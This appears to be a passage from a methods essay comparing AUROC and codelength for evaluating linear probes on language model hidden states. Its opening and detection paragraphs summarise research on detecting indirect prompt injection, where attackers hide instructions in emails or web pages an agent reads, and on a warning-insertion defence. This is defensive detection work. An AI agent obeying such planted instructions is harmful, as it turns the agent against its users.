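Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, used this score to detect attacks on AI agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Linear probes predicted from a hidden state whether the latest text the agent had retrieved contained such an attack. On the hardest test, where the attacks, the agent's instructions and the kinds of task were all new, the probes reached an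 AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models. Random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe scores may be slightly optimistic because each model's probe used the layer that did best on this same test.

Dong and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 on Qwen3-8B with 256 training examples. They also varied the size of the training set. With few examples, AUROC rose quickly on the training data but lagged on new attacks, and the gap narrowed as they added more examples. Their plot resembles a loss-data curve because it shows how much labelled data the probe needs.

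In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied a hidden state from the reasoning into a second run where the same model had to answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was now correct. They then trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the hidden state. They chose AUROC because only 17% of the copied states led to a correct answer with LLaMA 3.1 8B, and only 28% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

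They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by working out a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position one random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate there the same. The table gives selectivity in AUROC instead of accuracy, averaged over 25 tasks:

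| Model | AUROC | Selectivity, one random label per position | Selectivity, labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Position alone can't explain the probes' performance. The exception is a task about judging causes, where the probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.52 and almost no selectivity.

Some linguistic studies also mix several scores. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* tests seven models on six languages and scores each of its three tasks differently. It reports selectivity for parts of speech. For names, it reports the gain in F1 over a randomly reinitialised copy of the model, because it isn't obvious how to assign random labels to multi-word names. For news topics, it compares accuracy with that of an untrained LSTM. The online code works the same way for words, phrases and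 whole documents. It would also avoid the risk that one model has higher selectivity than another only because words are harder to identify from its representations.

### Why not use codelength?

A linear probe can memorise less, and memorisation was the original reason for counting the bits in the probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose linear probes because these should be simple enough to read out what a state encodes without learning the task. This argument is weaker for small datasets, because a hidden state usually contains thousands of numbers, and even a linear probe can usually fit any labels when there are fewer training examples than that.

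Small datasets also make the online code harder to use. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which in a dataset of 256 labels is about a quarter of one label. The researcher has to choose larger blocks, so the early blocks make up more of the total codelength.

For a detector, the most important results are how many attacks the probe misses and how many false alarms it raises, especially on new kinds of attack. If the examples are in random order, the online code instead measures how well the probe predicts more examples like those it has already seen. Dong and colleagues used their probe to decide when to insert a short warning into a model's reasoning. On difficult tests with Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the share of successful attacks from 34.6% to 0%. That reduction is a better measure of the detector's value than a number of bits would be.

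*Understanding AI from the Inside* also considers detection a suitable use of probes, because a detector only needs the information to be present and doesn't have to explain the model. The survey recommends considering MDL-based evaluation, but its six standards for probing studies don't mention codelength. They include control tasks, simple probes and tests with different seeds and data splits.

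AUROC is also less sensitive to how a researcher trains the probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas balanced their training data so that half of the states were successes, but tested on the natural mix. A probe that learned nothing from the balanced data would give every label a probability of 0.5, and so use 1 bit per label. For LLaMA, where 17% of the states succeed, encoding the labels using only that rate would take 0.66 bits per label. To get a sensible codelength, the researchers would have to train on the natural mix or correct the probe's probabilities.

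Habit is probably another reason. Zhang and colleagues kept F1 partly because readers could compare it with earlier results more easily than they could a newer measure. Computing time is a weaker reason, since the online code takes about as much computation as one additional ordinary probe.

AUROC's disadvantage is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If a probe gives every positive example a probability of 0.51 and every negative one 0.49, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but encoding each label still takes 0.97 bits. AUROC also doesn't show how many labels the probe needed, unless the researcher repeats the measurement with different amounts of data.

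### When label frequencies do the compressing

Codelength has its own trap when one label is rare. Suppose 95% of the labels are "no" and 5% are "yes". The uniform code takes 1 bit per label. A code that uses only the frequencies takes

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits

That is a compression of 3.5 without using the representation at all. The following table compares a probe on these labels with a probe on evenly split labels:

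| Labels | Frequencies alone (bits per label) | Probe (bits per label) | Compression | Uncertainty removed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% no, 5% yes | 0.286 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 50% no, 50% yes | 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 60% |

The first probe has higher compression, although it does little better than a code based only on label frequencies. The last column gives the fraction of that code's bits that the probe saves. This fraction is better than compression for comparing tasks with different label frequencies, but it still depends on dataset size.

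How a researcher sets up the labels can create the same problem. Voita and Titov treat part of speech as one choice among 48 tags, which takes 5.6 bits per word with the uniform code. Zhang and colleagues ask a separate yes-or-no question for each tag. With 48 questions per word, the uniform code takes 48 bits, but only one answer in 48 is "yes". A code that used only this fact would give a compression of 6.8. Their comparison of models isn't affected, because it uses codelengths on the same labels, but a compression based on their setup would look much too good.

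The test of highlight explanations needs the same care. If a model took its answer from the passage 95% of the time, a codelength of 0.29 bits would mean the importance scores were useless. Codelengths can rank explanation methods for one model and dataset, but they can't show whether explanations work better for one model than for another unless the label frequencies are similar.

### What should a result include?

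To check a codelength, a reader needs the following:

- **The number of labels (n) and classes (K).** These give the uniform codelength, n log₂ K bits. The researcher should also say whether the losses are in bits or nats, since mixing them can inflate the compression.
- **The label frequencies.** With these, the reader can work out how much of the compression the representation isn't responsible for.
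- **The block boundaries and the loss on each block.** The reader can then add up the total independently and see whether the ranking changed as more labels arrived.
- **The probe and its training.** This includes the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, stopping rule, any scaling of the inputs and any development labels. For the variational code, it also includes the prior.
- **The order of the examples and the random seeds.** With a 5% label, there is a 60% chance that the first ten examples don't include it at all, so one order isn't enough. Related examples should also stay in the same block. If states from one chain of reasoning were spread over several blocks, the probe could recognise the question instead of learning the property.
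- **Accuracy, or AUROC for a detector.** Every wrong prediction takes at least 1 bit. If a probe is still wrong 5% of the time at the end of training, a codelength far below 0.05 bits per label is probably a mistake.
- **A baseline on the same labels.** A probe that sees no input at all shows what the frequencies achieve. An untrained copy of the network, or word vectors without context, shows how much a probe can do with simpler information. All of them should use the same blocks and the same order as the main result.
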